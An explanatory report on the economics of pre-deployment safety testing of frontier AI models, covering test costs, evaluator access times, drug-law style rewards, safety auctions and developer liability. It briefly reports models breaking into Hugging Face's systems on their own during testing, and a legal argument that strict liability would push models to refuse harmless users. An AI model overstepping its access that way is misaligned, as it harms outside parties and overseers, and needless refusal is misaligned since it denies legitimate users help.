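# Economic incentives for pre-deployment safety evaluation of frontier AI models

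## Why developers test less than the public would want

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that develops it also decides when to release it, and most leading developers first run some tests, usually called pre-deployment evaluation. They check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it behaves unsafely unprompted, and how easily people can get around its safeguards.

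Safety evaluation costs the developer money and delays its income. Much of the benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy the model, such as patients whose hospital avoids a cyberattack that the model could have enabled. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will tend to do too little of anything that mostly benefits others.

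### What an evaluation consists of

The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, usually assess first what harm a malicious user could do with the model, and then whether their safeguards would prevent it, according to the forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025).

Capability testing often starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For example, testers might give a model software tools and count how many hacking exercises it completes. They have to try hard to get the model to succeed, because one that fails under a careless set-up may succeed under a better one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the non-profit evaluator METR, developers' policies call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training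 and both before and after release.

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model would help a real attacker. To find out, a developer can run what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. Novices rehearse the main steps of, for example, a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. If testing reveals a serious defect, the developer can retrain the model, add safeguards, limit access or hold back the release.

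Outside evaluators also test frontier models. Some are private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Others are government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers submit voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that the field has a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, most of whom can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Philanthropists and developers pay for most of the private work, while the UK institute has about £66 million a year in funding. Developers therefore don't pay the full cost of testing their models.

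### What it costs

Computing is the best-documented cost. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one run of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $197. Newer tests, in which a model works for hours as an agent, cost far more. One run of PaperBench, where the model has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a 2026 article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Single runs are also noisy. A sweep of nine models across nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and repeating every run eight times would bring that to roughly $320,000. Even so, the article calls evaluation a "rounding error" beside the $50 million to $100 million cost of training a frontier language model.

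Some tests need expensive materials. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, says a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the one rough estimate of what staff and outside evaluators cost per model. It put the extra testing required by a draft of the European AI Act at €0.36–0.64 million for internal work (five additional people for three months or more) and €0.10–0.41 million for an external evaluation, together less than 1% of the investment in the model. These figures are better read as a floor, because The Future Society was arguing for the rule, it left out the testing that developers already did, and the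 figures predate the costly agent tests. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, mxschons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, guesses that AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage on assurance of all kinds, compared with 50–90% of research and development costs for drugs, though the drug figure includes failed candidates and manufacturing quality. No developer appears to have published its own total for testing one model.

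Time is the other cost. A blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. A selection:

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
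| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the models listed, only GPT-5 had an evaluation period close to that. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Many developers don't disclose how long evaluations last, so the list may not be typical. However, some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks.

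None of these figures measures delay, though. An evaluator may have a model for three weeks while the developer finishes other work on it, in which case the testing does not delay the release. The developer cares about how much longer the release has to wait because of testing, and what each week of waiting costs. There seem to be no published figures for either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, but it does not estimate the cost.

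### The decision rule

A developer that weighs only its own money will test if

R + pL > C + dm

Here R is any reward for testing, p is the chance that testing finds and removes a serious defect, and L is the loss the developer itself would then avoid (damages, departing customers, the cost of an emergency fix). On the other side, C is the direct cost of the test, d is the number of weeks it delays release, and m is the profit margin lost per week.

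Society has a further reason to want the test: H, the harm to everyone else that the defect would have caused. It should also ignore R, since whatever the developer receives as a reward somebody else pays. As a first approximation, then, the test is worth having if

p(L + H) > C + dm

In a hypothetical case, a test costs $20 million and delays release by four weeks, which costs the developer another $50 million a week. The test has a 2% chance of catching a defect that would cost the developer $2 billion and other people $20 billion. Nobody offers a reward for testing. The developer's expected benefit is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is less than the total cost of $220 million, so it does not test. The expected benefit to everyone, including the developer, is 2% of $22 billion, or $440 million. That is twice the cost, so the test should be run. The missing incentive is $180 million,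 the difference between the cost of testing and the developer's expected benefit.

The direct cost hardly matters here, even though $20 million is more than ten times the highest estimate from The Future Society. If the test caused no delay, the developer would pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. It would also accept a delay of up to 0.4 weeks, just under three days, while society would accept more than eight weeks on the same figures. An obvious compromise is to run a short test, but a short test finds less, so p depends on d, which the simple rule ignores. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats this more fully in a formal model, in which competition pushes developers to keep evaluation periods short and predictable, investment in tests falls behind AI capabilities, and the tests eventually become unlikely to detect that an AI model has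 crossed a danger threshold. The paper derives this prediction from assumptions about racing developers, without data on what any of them spends.

The result also depends on H, the harm to others, which nobody can measure in advance. If H were $5 billion, the total expected benefit of the test would be $140 million, which is less than its cost. The break-even point is $9 billion. Developers test too little only if the harm to others is large relative to the cost of waiting, so people who think catastrophic misuse is unlikely will reasonably want less testing.

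The developer loses $200 million in sales while it waits, but some of its customers will buy from a rival in the meantime, and the rival gains what the developer loses. If $120 million of the lost margin went to rivals, the cost to society would be $100 million rather than $220 million, and the case for testing would be stronger than it first looked. But customers who wait lose some value beyond the price they would have paid, and a rival's model may be no safer, both of which weaken the case. How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on how close its competitors are. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a front-runner with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

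Testing can itself cause harm. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable and misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. This is a good reason to start testing earlier and contain it better. It weakens the case for treating the last weeks before release as the critical period, but the externality remains because outsiders still bear harm that the developer does not pay for.

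The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws on theory and on studies of other industries, in which firms tend to underinvest in safety when they face stiff competition, high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects. AI development appears to share these features, but the report notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. In terms of the rule, such harm counts towards H but not L. L is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

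### Copied methods and invisible quality

Working out how to test for a new danger is expensive, and others can use much of what the developer learns. Suppose a developer spends a year designing a good simulation of a biological attack. Once it publishes the method, or an evaluator who helped with it moves on to the next client, rivals can test their own models at a fraction of the price. Brundage and colleagues count this spread of good practice among the advantages of outside auditors who work with several companies. The public benefits from it, but a company deciding whether to pay for the design work must expect competitors to get part of the return.

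Keeping tests private protects that return but wastes money on repeated testing. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each paying to run the same benchmark on overlapping models, because almost nobody publishes detailed results that others could reuse.

Customers could make up for some of this by paying more for well-tested models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs of its failures, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises investment in safety. But they pay to avoid their own losses, and a bank that buys a customer-service model has little reason to pay for tests of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the commentator Leicht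 similarly distinguishes narrow assurance services, which find buyers without policy support, from evaluations for larger dangers, which depend on it.

Buyers also have to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that if customers cannot learn how safe a product is, companies have an incentive to underinvest even in the safety those customers want. Two developers can both announce that outside experts tested their models, even if one gave the experts three weeks and full cooperation and the other gave them three days and a slow connection. Few customers could tell which was which. Brundage and colleagues warn that this leads to adverse selection, in which a careful firm spends more on safety while a less careful one makes similar claims at lower cost.

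### Closing the gap

The rule leaves three ways to get developers to run the missing test. The first is to raise R by giving those who test a reward, such as an exclusive right to sell, a faster review or a government contract. In the example, the reward would have to be worth at least $180 million. The second is to raise L by making the developer pay for more of the harm that now falls on others. Its own expected loss from a defect would have to rise from $2 billion to $11 billion. The third is to ban the release of untested models. The developer would then weigh the $220 million cost of testing against everything the model would ever earn, and at $50 million a week it would recover that cost in less than five weeks.

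## Rewarding tested models with exclusivity, faster review or prizes

In the previous section's example, a developer needs another $180 million before it will run a test that is worth running for society. A government could pay that sum in cash, or it could offer a reward that doesn't appear in a budget, such as a period without certain competitors or a faster decision from a regulator. The United States has rewarded drug companies this way since the 1980s, so there is a long record of what such rewards achieve.

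Rewards are attractive because a developer can earn one by running a test and submitting the results, without anyone having to prove causation or fault. Before a court makes a developer pay for harm, somebody usually has to prove that the model caused it and that the developer was at fault, which is difficult when the harm is diffuse or appears years later.

Rewards can also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise pay for. Historically, only a quarter of the drugs on the US market had enough data to support official instructions for use in children, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, JAMA, 2007). In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months of exclusivity, meaning protection from certain competitors, if they ran trials in children. By June 2010 the offer had led to new labelling on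 386 drug products, according to *Costs and Benefits of Selected Policy Tools to Promote Drug Development* (RTI International, 2017), a report for the US health department.

The same report notes that exclusivity requires no direct government spending, which may explain why lawmakers like it. Customers pay for it through higher prices, and the government is often one of those customers. The Obama administration expected to save federal health programmes $4 billion over ten years by cutting the exclusivity of biologic drugs, such as vaccines, from twelve years to seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014).

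### How US drug law does it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug for sale in the United States only after trials show that it is safe and effective. Since 1984, makers of generic copies have been able to rely on the original company's trials instead of repeating them. Exclusivity delays the copies so that the original company can earn back what it spent on the trials. It is separate from a patent, and the FDA enforces it by withholding approval from the competitor, so the company doesn't have to sue.

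| Reward | Length | What earns it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-drug exclusivity | 5 years | An active ingredient new to the FDA | Copies that rely on the company's data |
| New-study exclusivity | 3 years | A new human study essential to approving a change, such as a new use | Copies of that change that rely on the company's data |
| Orphan-drug exclusivity | 7 years | Approval of a drug for a rare disease | The same drug for the same use, whoever tested it |
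| Paediatric exclusivity | 6 months on top of existing protection | Trials in children that the FDA has requested | Whatever the existing protection blocks |

The five-year and three-year rewards are forms of data exclusivity, which stops a competitor from using the first company's data but lets it run its own trials. Orphan-drug exclusivity is market exclusivity, which keeps a competitor out even if it has run its own trials. The Congressional Research Service points out that the difference matters little to firms that could never afford the trials.

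The three-year reward is the one most closely tied to a particular test. Under FDA's *New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity (3-Year Exclusivity) for Drug Products* (2026), a draft guidance, the applicant must have run or sponsored a new study in human subjects that the agency needed to approve the change. The protection covers only the change that the study supported, so if a company tests an old drug against a second disease, competitors can keep selling copies for the first.

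Paediatric exclusivity is more generous. The FDA sends the company a written request that specifies, among other things, how many patients to study and when to report. The company can refuse. If it completes the trials to the agency's satisfaction, it gets six more months of protection on every product with that active ingredient, including those it sells for adults. It gets the extra six months even if the trials show that the drug doesn't work in children.

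Congress has also rewarded companies with faster review. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has received a priority review voucher, and in 2012 Congress extended the offer to rare childhood diseases. The company can use the voucher to speed up the review of a different drug or sell the voucher to another company (Ridley, 2017, *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*). A small company might develop a malaria drug that will never make much money, then sell the voucher to a large company that uses it to bring a heart drug to market about four months sooner. According to Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?*, the average price across 44 known sales since 2014 was $140 million, adjusted for inflation. Prices ranged from $22 million to $474 million.

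### Overpaying, and paying for work already done

Critics in Congress called paediatric exclusivity a windfall for drug companies. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing what trials of nine drugs cost with what the companies earned from the extra six months. The net return ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. For each dollar spent on trials, it ranged from a loss of 68 cents to a gain of almost $74. The size of the reward depends on how well the drug already sells, not on what the trial cost or how much children stood to benefit. Li and colleagues concluded that the programme overcompensates best-selling drugs, as *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, an article from the industry's side, acknowledges.

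A larger study by Sinha and colleagues in 2018 found much the same. It covered 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012, for which companies spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Among the drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million and the median ratio of net return to investment was 680%, as *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* reports. For 31 of the drugs, at least one trial showed safety and efficacy in children. Still, Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government consider funding such trials directly. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (2024) estimates that the cancer drug ruxolitinib, an extreme case, earns $741 million from its six extra months of exclusivity. Trials for the drugs in that study cost an average of $39 million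 per exclusivity.

Companies also choose which drugs to test. RTI International cites research by Olson and Yin, who found that companies favoured high-revenue drugs over those that were medically important to children. A reward tied to an AI model's sales would have a similar bias, but probably a less harmful one. More people can misuse a popular model, so its sales are a better guide to potential harm than a drug's adult sales are to children's needs. RTI also raises the idea of ending a drug's exclusivity once its revenue passes a limit, such as $2 billion. The reward for an AI model could similarly end once the developer had gained the missing $180 million, though it may not be possible to estimate that figure for a real model.

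It is less clear that vouchers change what companies do. RTI warned in its report to the health department that each of the seven incentives it compared, including vouchers, may reward companies for some drugs they would have developed anyway. *Priority without progress* (2026) examined all 14 vouchers that the FDA awarded for tropical-disease products between 2007 and 2024. The median product had its first approval anywhere, or its first use in an affected country, 8.7 years before the FDA approved it, so the vouchers had mostly rewarded companies for seeking American approval of established treatments.

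Longer exclusivity for antibiotics raises the same doubt. Congress added five years in 2012, and by October 2016 the FDA had approved six drugs with the qualifying designation, all of which were already in late development when the law passed. AI developers could likewise claim rewards for tests they already run. The government wants to reward only additional testing, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company would have done without the reward.

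### Bad news earns no exclusivity

When the FDA proposed its exclusivity rules in 1989, it said that a study showing a drug to be safer than previously thought might earn three years of exclusivity if the result permitted broader use, but that a study establishing new risks would earn none. Koblitz, Karst and Wicks (2026), in *FDA Guidance Sheds (Some) New Light on 3-Year New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity*, quote the agency's reason: "protection of the public health demands that all products' labeling contain all relevant warnings." If one company had exclusive rights to a warning, other makers of the same drug would have to leave it off their labels, and their patients would not learn of the danger.

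The FDA decides case by case, and it has rewarded some safety studies with exclusivity. The label of Travatan, an eye drug, used to say that nobody had studied it in patients with kidney or liver problems. The company ran the study, found no clinically relevant changes, and received exclusivity for the new wording. In 1997 a senior official overruled her staff to reward studies of a new formulation of the anaesthetic Diprivan, noting that the studies had provided considerable reassurance about its safety. A company that wants three more years of exclusivity therefore has good reason to study safety questions when it expects reassuring results.

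AI safety tests are mostly meant to find dangers. If a government copied the FDA's rule, it would reward evidence that a model is harmless but not the discovery that it can help someone make a pathogen. Paediatric exclusivity avoids this problem because the company gets its six months whatever the trials show, but that works only if the drug is already on sale to adults. A developer that finds a serious danger before release may be unable to sell the model, which would make exclusivity over it worthless.

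A tradable voucher could avoid the problem. The developer would earn it by completing an agreed test, whether or not the model passed. It could then withhold a dangerous model and either use the voucher for its next model or sell the voucher to a competitor. This would differ from the drug programme, in which a company gets a voucher only if the FDA approves its product.

The FDA's reason for its rule also applies to AI. If a test finds a way around safeguards that works on several companies' models, all of those companies need to know. A government could give the tested model's developer a sales advantage, but it should not let the developer keep the finding secret.

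### What could be exclusive in AI

Drug exclusivity works because the protected product is easy to define. Two pills with the same active ingredient are the same drug, and the FDA can refuse to approve the second. But RTI International notes that exclusivity can't prevent competition from a different drug for the same condition. Nearly all competition among frontier AI models is of this kind, because rival models are different products that customers can use for many of the same jobs.

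Data exclusivity is valuable to drug companies because makers of generics need the original trial data to win approval. An AI developer in the United States can release a model without submitting any test data, so a ban on using a competitor's data would not hinder it. Exclusivity could become valuable if the law required testing and allowed a company that adapts someone else's model to rely on the original tests.

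A legislature could go further and grant exclusive rights to a capability. For example, the first developer to test a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own might get the sole right to sell that function. But general-purpose models gain such skills as they get better at programming, and a regulator would have to decide when a rival's programming assistant had become a hacking tool. The rival would also have to remove the skill or block its use, and customers could turn to a foreign model or download one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it run. If the exclusivity worked, companies defending their networks would depend on a single supplier for a tool they badly need.

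Reserving a class of customers, such as hospitals or banks, would be easier to police because regulators already oversee them. An untested model could still reach a hospital inside another company's software, so the rule would also have to cover suppliers. The reward might also be too small. If hospitals supply a tenth of the developer's $50 million weekly margin and exclusivity doubles what it earns from them, the developer gains $5 million a week and needs 36 weeks to collect $180 million. Congress would have to create the exclusive right, as it did for drugs, because US antitrust law forbids competitors to divide customers by agreement.

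A head start on release could be worth more. The regulator would let the tested model go on sale while holding back competing models for a fixed time. If the head start is worth $30 million a week, it has to last six weeks to supply the $180 million. But on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines benchmark results, the leading model kept the top place for a median of only about seven weeks (Epoch AI, 2026).

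If the six weeks of exclusivity begin on release day, they mostly overlap with the developer's lead of about seven weeks, when no better model would have appeared anyway, so each week is probably worth less than $30 million. They would be worth more if they began when the lead ran out, as paediatric exclusivity begins when a drug's other protection ends. But the regulator would then be keeping a better model off the market from about the seventh week to the thirteenth. If rivals keep to their own timetables, spending four weeks on testing also cuts the developer's lead from seven weeks to three.

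The effect also depends on which competitors have to wait. If the regulator delays only untested models, rivals can avoid the wait by testing theirs. Once every developer tests, none has a head start and the reward disappears, but the threat of delay remains. Testing leaves a developer in the example $180 million worse off, so if each week of delay costs it $50 million, a wait longer than 3.6 weeks would make testing cheaper than not testing, and the scheme would in effect be a mild legal requirement.

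The regulator could instead hold back every competitor, tested or not, as happens with orphan drugs. The reward would then keep its value, but the public would have to wait for models that may be safer than the one on sale. Developers would also have a reason to finish testing quickly, since only the first to finish would be rewarded.

Faster review would reward a developer without restricting competitors, but it has value only if developers must wait for review before release. Submission to CAISI is voluntary, so a developer that finds the process slow can release without it. If a law required a review of 20 business days, the figure in the EU's code of practice, a developer that loses $50 million for each week of delay would need to save 3.6 weeks to gain $180 million. That would leave two working days for the review. A voucher could safely cut the time a model waits for a reviewer, but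 that wait may be shorter than 3.6 weeks.

Faster review for one company can mean slower review for others. In 2025 the FDA launched a second kind of voucher, which companies may not sell, and promised winners a decision in 30 to 60 days. Brookings considers 120 to 150 days more realistic and warns that the agency may move staff from other applications to keep these reviews on schedule. A government AI institute with few specialists would face the same choice. If it honored one developer's voucher by taking biosecurity experts off another developer's model, there might be no more testing overall than before.

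### Prizes

The decision rule treated a reward as a mere transfer, which is roughly true of cash but less true of exclusivity, because exclusivity raises prices and leads some customers to go without. A prize avoids that waste and need not depend on sales. RTI describes why this appeals to people who want new antibiotics. Doctors should use a new antibiotic sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company that earns its money from volume has the wrong incentive. An AI model with a useful but dangerous skill raises a similar problem. Exclusivity would reward the developer for selling the skill as widely as possible, whereas a prize could pay for the test even if the developer then offered the skill to only a few customers.

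Unlike exclusivity, a prize needs a budget. If five developers each released four frontier models a year and each release required a $180 million prize, the government would spend $3.6 billion annually. A tax credit for testing would cost less but also achieve less. Even if it covered the entire $20 million direct cost in the example, the developer would still be $160 million short, because most of its losses are from missed sales during the delay.

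A prize achieves more for the same money when it pays for methods that everyone can use. The ALS Biomarker Prize, which the organisation Prize4Life launched in 2006 and awarded in 2011, rewarded a research tool rather than a drug. RTI International thinks the prize may eventually get credit for greatly reducing the cost of mid-stage trials for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. A government could similarly offer a prize for a faster simulation of a biological attack, on condition that the winner shares the method with other evaluators. One payment would then lower the cost of testing many models. Developers are reluctant to pay for new tests that competitors can copy, but a government offering this prize would want the method copied.

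### An auction for safer models

A head start loses its value once every developer has tested its models. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward that stays scarce because a developer must beat a competitor to win it. The scheme assumes a regulator already has the power to keep unsafe models off the market. The reward is meant to make developers do better than the legal minimum.

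The regulator first announces a minimum safety score, a deadline, a common release date and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster deployment. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model. The regulator scores it and rejects any model below the minimum. It pairs the remaining models at random, and the higher scorer in each pair wins the premium. The loser may still release its model. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every participant pays its bid, here the money spent on safety, whether it wins or not.

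A minimum score alone gives developers no reason to exceed it. If reaching the minimum costs T, a developer that spends more than T gets the same permission to release as one that spends exactly T. Each developer therefore spends T, or stays out if the release is worth less than that. The premium gives developers a reason to spend more, because each extra dollar spent on safety improves a model's chance of beating the other model in its pair.

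How much more a developer spends depends on v, the value it places on the premium. Other developers know the range of such values but not each one's own. Let F(v) be the share of developers that value the premium at less than v. If those who value it more also spend more, F(v) is the developer's chance of winning. In equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing its own spending, each one spends

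T + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

The term vF(v) is the developer's expected winnings. The integral is the part it keeps as profit, and it spends the rest on safety beyond the minimum. Suppose developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. A developer that values it at $60 million will beat 60% of its competitors, so its expected winnings are $36 million. The integral is $18 million, which leaves $18 million for extra safety. On these assumptions, every developer spends half of its expected winnings on extra safety, so the regulator gives away $2 of premium for each extra dollar of safety spending.

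Random pairing can be unfair because the two safest models might be drawn against each other, leaving one developer with nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest either repeating the draw many times and dividing the premium according to the number of wins, or paying each developer according to its model's rank. With payment by rank, the developer of the median model would receive half the premium.

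The paper tests the scheme by calculation and simulation. In 100,000 simulated contests, a developer that raised or lowered its spending from the equilibrium by as much as 50% always did worse on average. Compared with a simple minimum score, the auction raised participation by up to about 15% and spending on compliance by about 20%. These figures rest on assumed distributions of what a release and a premium are worth, not on data from any AI company. In the simulations, the premium made up a large share of what the developer stood to gain, a quarter on average. The paper's illustrations include a $10,000 tax credit and a new Google model worth $3 billion to its developer, and a premium of $10,000 would make no difference to a release worth that much.

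The results also depend on the assumption that spending more raises a model's score. Bornstein and colleagues support this with an experiment on image classifiers that label faces by gender. When they raised the share of minority faces in the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38, so spending more on data collection would produce a fairer classifier. This may not hold for dangerous capabilities. A developer that spends another $10 million on a thorough search for biological risks may discover a problem and score lower than a competitor that never looked. The 20% increase in spending also does not mean a 20% increase in safety, since the paper reports no measured relation between the two for frontier models.

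A single score also has to combine very different risks. Bornstein and colleagues cite the rule that respirators must filter at least 95% of airborne particles, and propose a weighted total where one measure isn't enough. A model could then make up for weak protection against biological misuse with excellent privacy. The regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each risk, but the contest above those minimums would still depend on how the regulator weighted the risks. The main analysis also assumes that developers and the regulator draw their test data from the same distribution, but a regulator looking for weaknesses the developer missed would deliberately use different data. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the evaluation to future work.

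The common release date could cost a developer more than the premium is worth. A developer that misses the deadline has to wait for the next auction, and one that finishes early has to wait for the others. If each week of delay costs $50 million, a developer that finishes four weeks early would lose $200 million, twice the highest value that any developer placed on the premium in the example above. Holding auctions more often would shorten the wait, but with so few frontier developers, some auctions might have only one entrant and therefore no competition.

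## Making developers liable for harm that testing would have caught

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, needs no prize fund or restriction on competitors. In the decision rule, it raises L, the developer's own loss from a defect. In the running example, L has to rise from $2 billion to $11 billion before testing pays. The developer would therefore have to expect to pay at least $9 billion, or 45%, of the $20 billion that the defect costs other people, so liability can work even if courts don't compensate victims in full.

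Liability also leaves the choice of tests to the company that knows the model best. A regulator that requires a particular simulation of a biological attack has to choose one that works. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has reason to look for the cheapest test that catches the problem, including one that no regulator has heard of. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this argument in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California, and add that liability requires less political agreement than detailed rules do. People who disagree about H, the harm to others, don't have to agree on its size first. A developer that thinks catastrophic misuse is very unlikely can act on that belief, but it has to pay for the harm if it turns out to be wrong.

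Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage their emissions do. Nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tax it before release, so damages awarded after harm occurs have to replace the tax. The comparison holds only if developers estimate their own risks reasonably well. If a developer thinks a defect is a tenth as likely as it is, the developer will test too little no matter how generously courts compensate victims.

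### What the victim has to prove

Most American lawsuits over accidental injury depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises, as a former Federal Trade Commission official explained to a panel covered by Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company owes a precaution if

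cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

In the example, the test costs $220 million including the delay and has a 2% chance of preventing $20 billion of harm to others, an expected benefit of $400 million. A developer that skips the test is therefore negligent and owes $20 billion if the defect causes that harm. If it runs the test, it owes nothing, even for harm from a defect that the test missed.

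Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. US law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and Weil, a law professor, wants courts to apply it to developing frontier AI too.

If courts never made mistakes, the developer in the example would run the test under either rule, since it would spend $220 million to avoid an expected loss of $440 million. In practice, a negligence claim can fail because the victim can't prove what the missing test would have found. Suppose 5% of models have a serious defect and the test catches 40% of those defects, which together give the 2% in the example. US civil courts usually require the victim to show that the failure more likely than not caused the injury, so a victim who can show only a 40% chance that the test would have caught the defect loses. The developer knows this, so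 L falls back to $2 billion and the developer skips a test that was worth running.

Strict liability avoids this problem, because the victim has to prove only that the model caused the harm. The test lowers the developer's chance of paying $20 billion from 5% to 3%, which reduces its expected liability by the full $400 million. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to invent better tests, whereas under negligence it has little reason to go beyond the tests a court would expect.

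The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model does to outsiders but couldn't charge them for the good it does. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code that a criminal could also use. If the developer is strictly liable for any crime committed with the code, it has a strong incentive to have the model refuse, even if this user is almost certainly harmless. A general subsidy for AI development wouldn't change that incentive, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

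One compromise is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid without human help seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code does, or one that finds them only in simple code. Courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and he expects more developers to have such models.

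He would rather adapt negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a human, a court would let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help victims who can't find out which tests the developer ran. They would still have to prove causation, and the developer could still avoid liability by showing that it had behaved reasonably.

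### Why liability may discourage testing

If a developer's staff find that a model helps novices make a pathogen, and someone later uses the model that way, the victims' lawyers can use the test report as evidence that the developer knew of the risk. If the developer had never tested for the risk, the lawyers would have to argue that it should have. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This especially worries him because society relies on developers to discover them.

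Liability probably discourages some tests more than others. A developer has little reason to avoid testing for a defect that it can fix in a week, since it can keep proof that it fixed the defect. It has more reason to avoid an open-ended search for dangers, which might find some that it can't afford to fix. Strict liability would reduce this problem because the developer would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, though its test records might still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm.

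Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that government bodies or neutral experts should make sure developers investigate. An earlier article he wrote with two co-authors described tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries, as mostly a way to fill the gap until such regulation exists. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, since Weil and Arnold also welcome outside evaluation, which gives courts better evidence. They oppose excusing developers from lawsuits in return for it, an exchange the next section examines.

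### When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Suppose the developer in the example has only $5 billion to lose. A court can award victims $20 billion, but they will never collect most of it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. L can't rise above $5 billion, so the developer's expected benefit from testing is 2% of that, or $100 million, which is still $120 million less than the test costs. Liability has closed only a third of the original gap. The developer would now accept a delay of eight working days, up from two without liability. It might therefore run a shorter test, which would find less.

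If a developer can pay at most $5 billion in damages, liability gives it the same incentive to prevent a $20 billion disaster as a $200 billion one. The largest AI companies could pay much more, but every company has a limit, and some of the disasters that worry safety researchers would leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of such catastrophes in advance. When a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer also risked.

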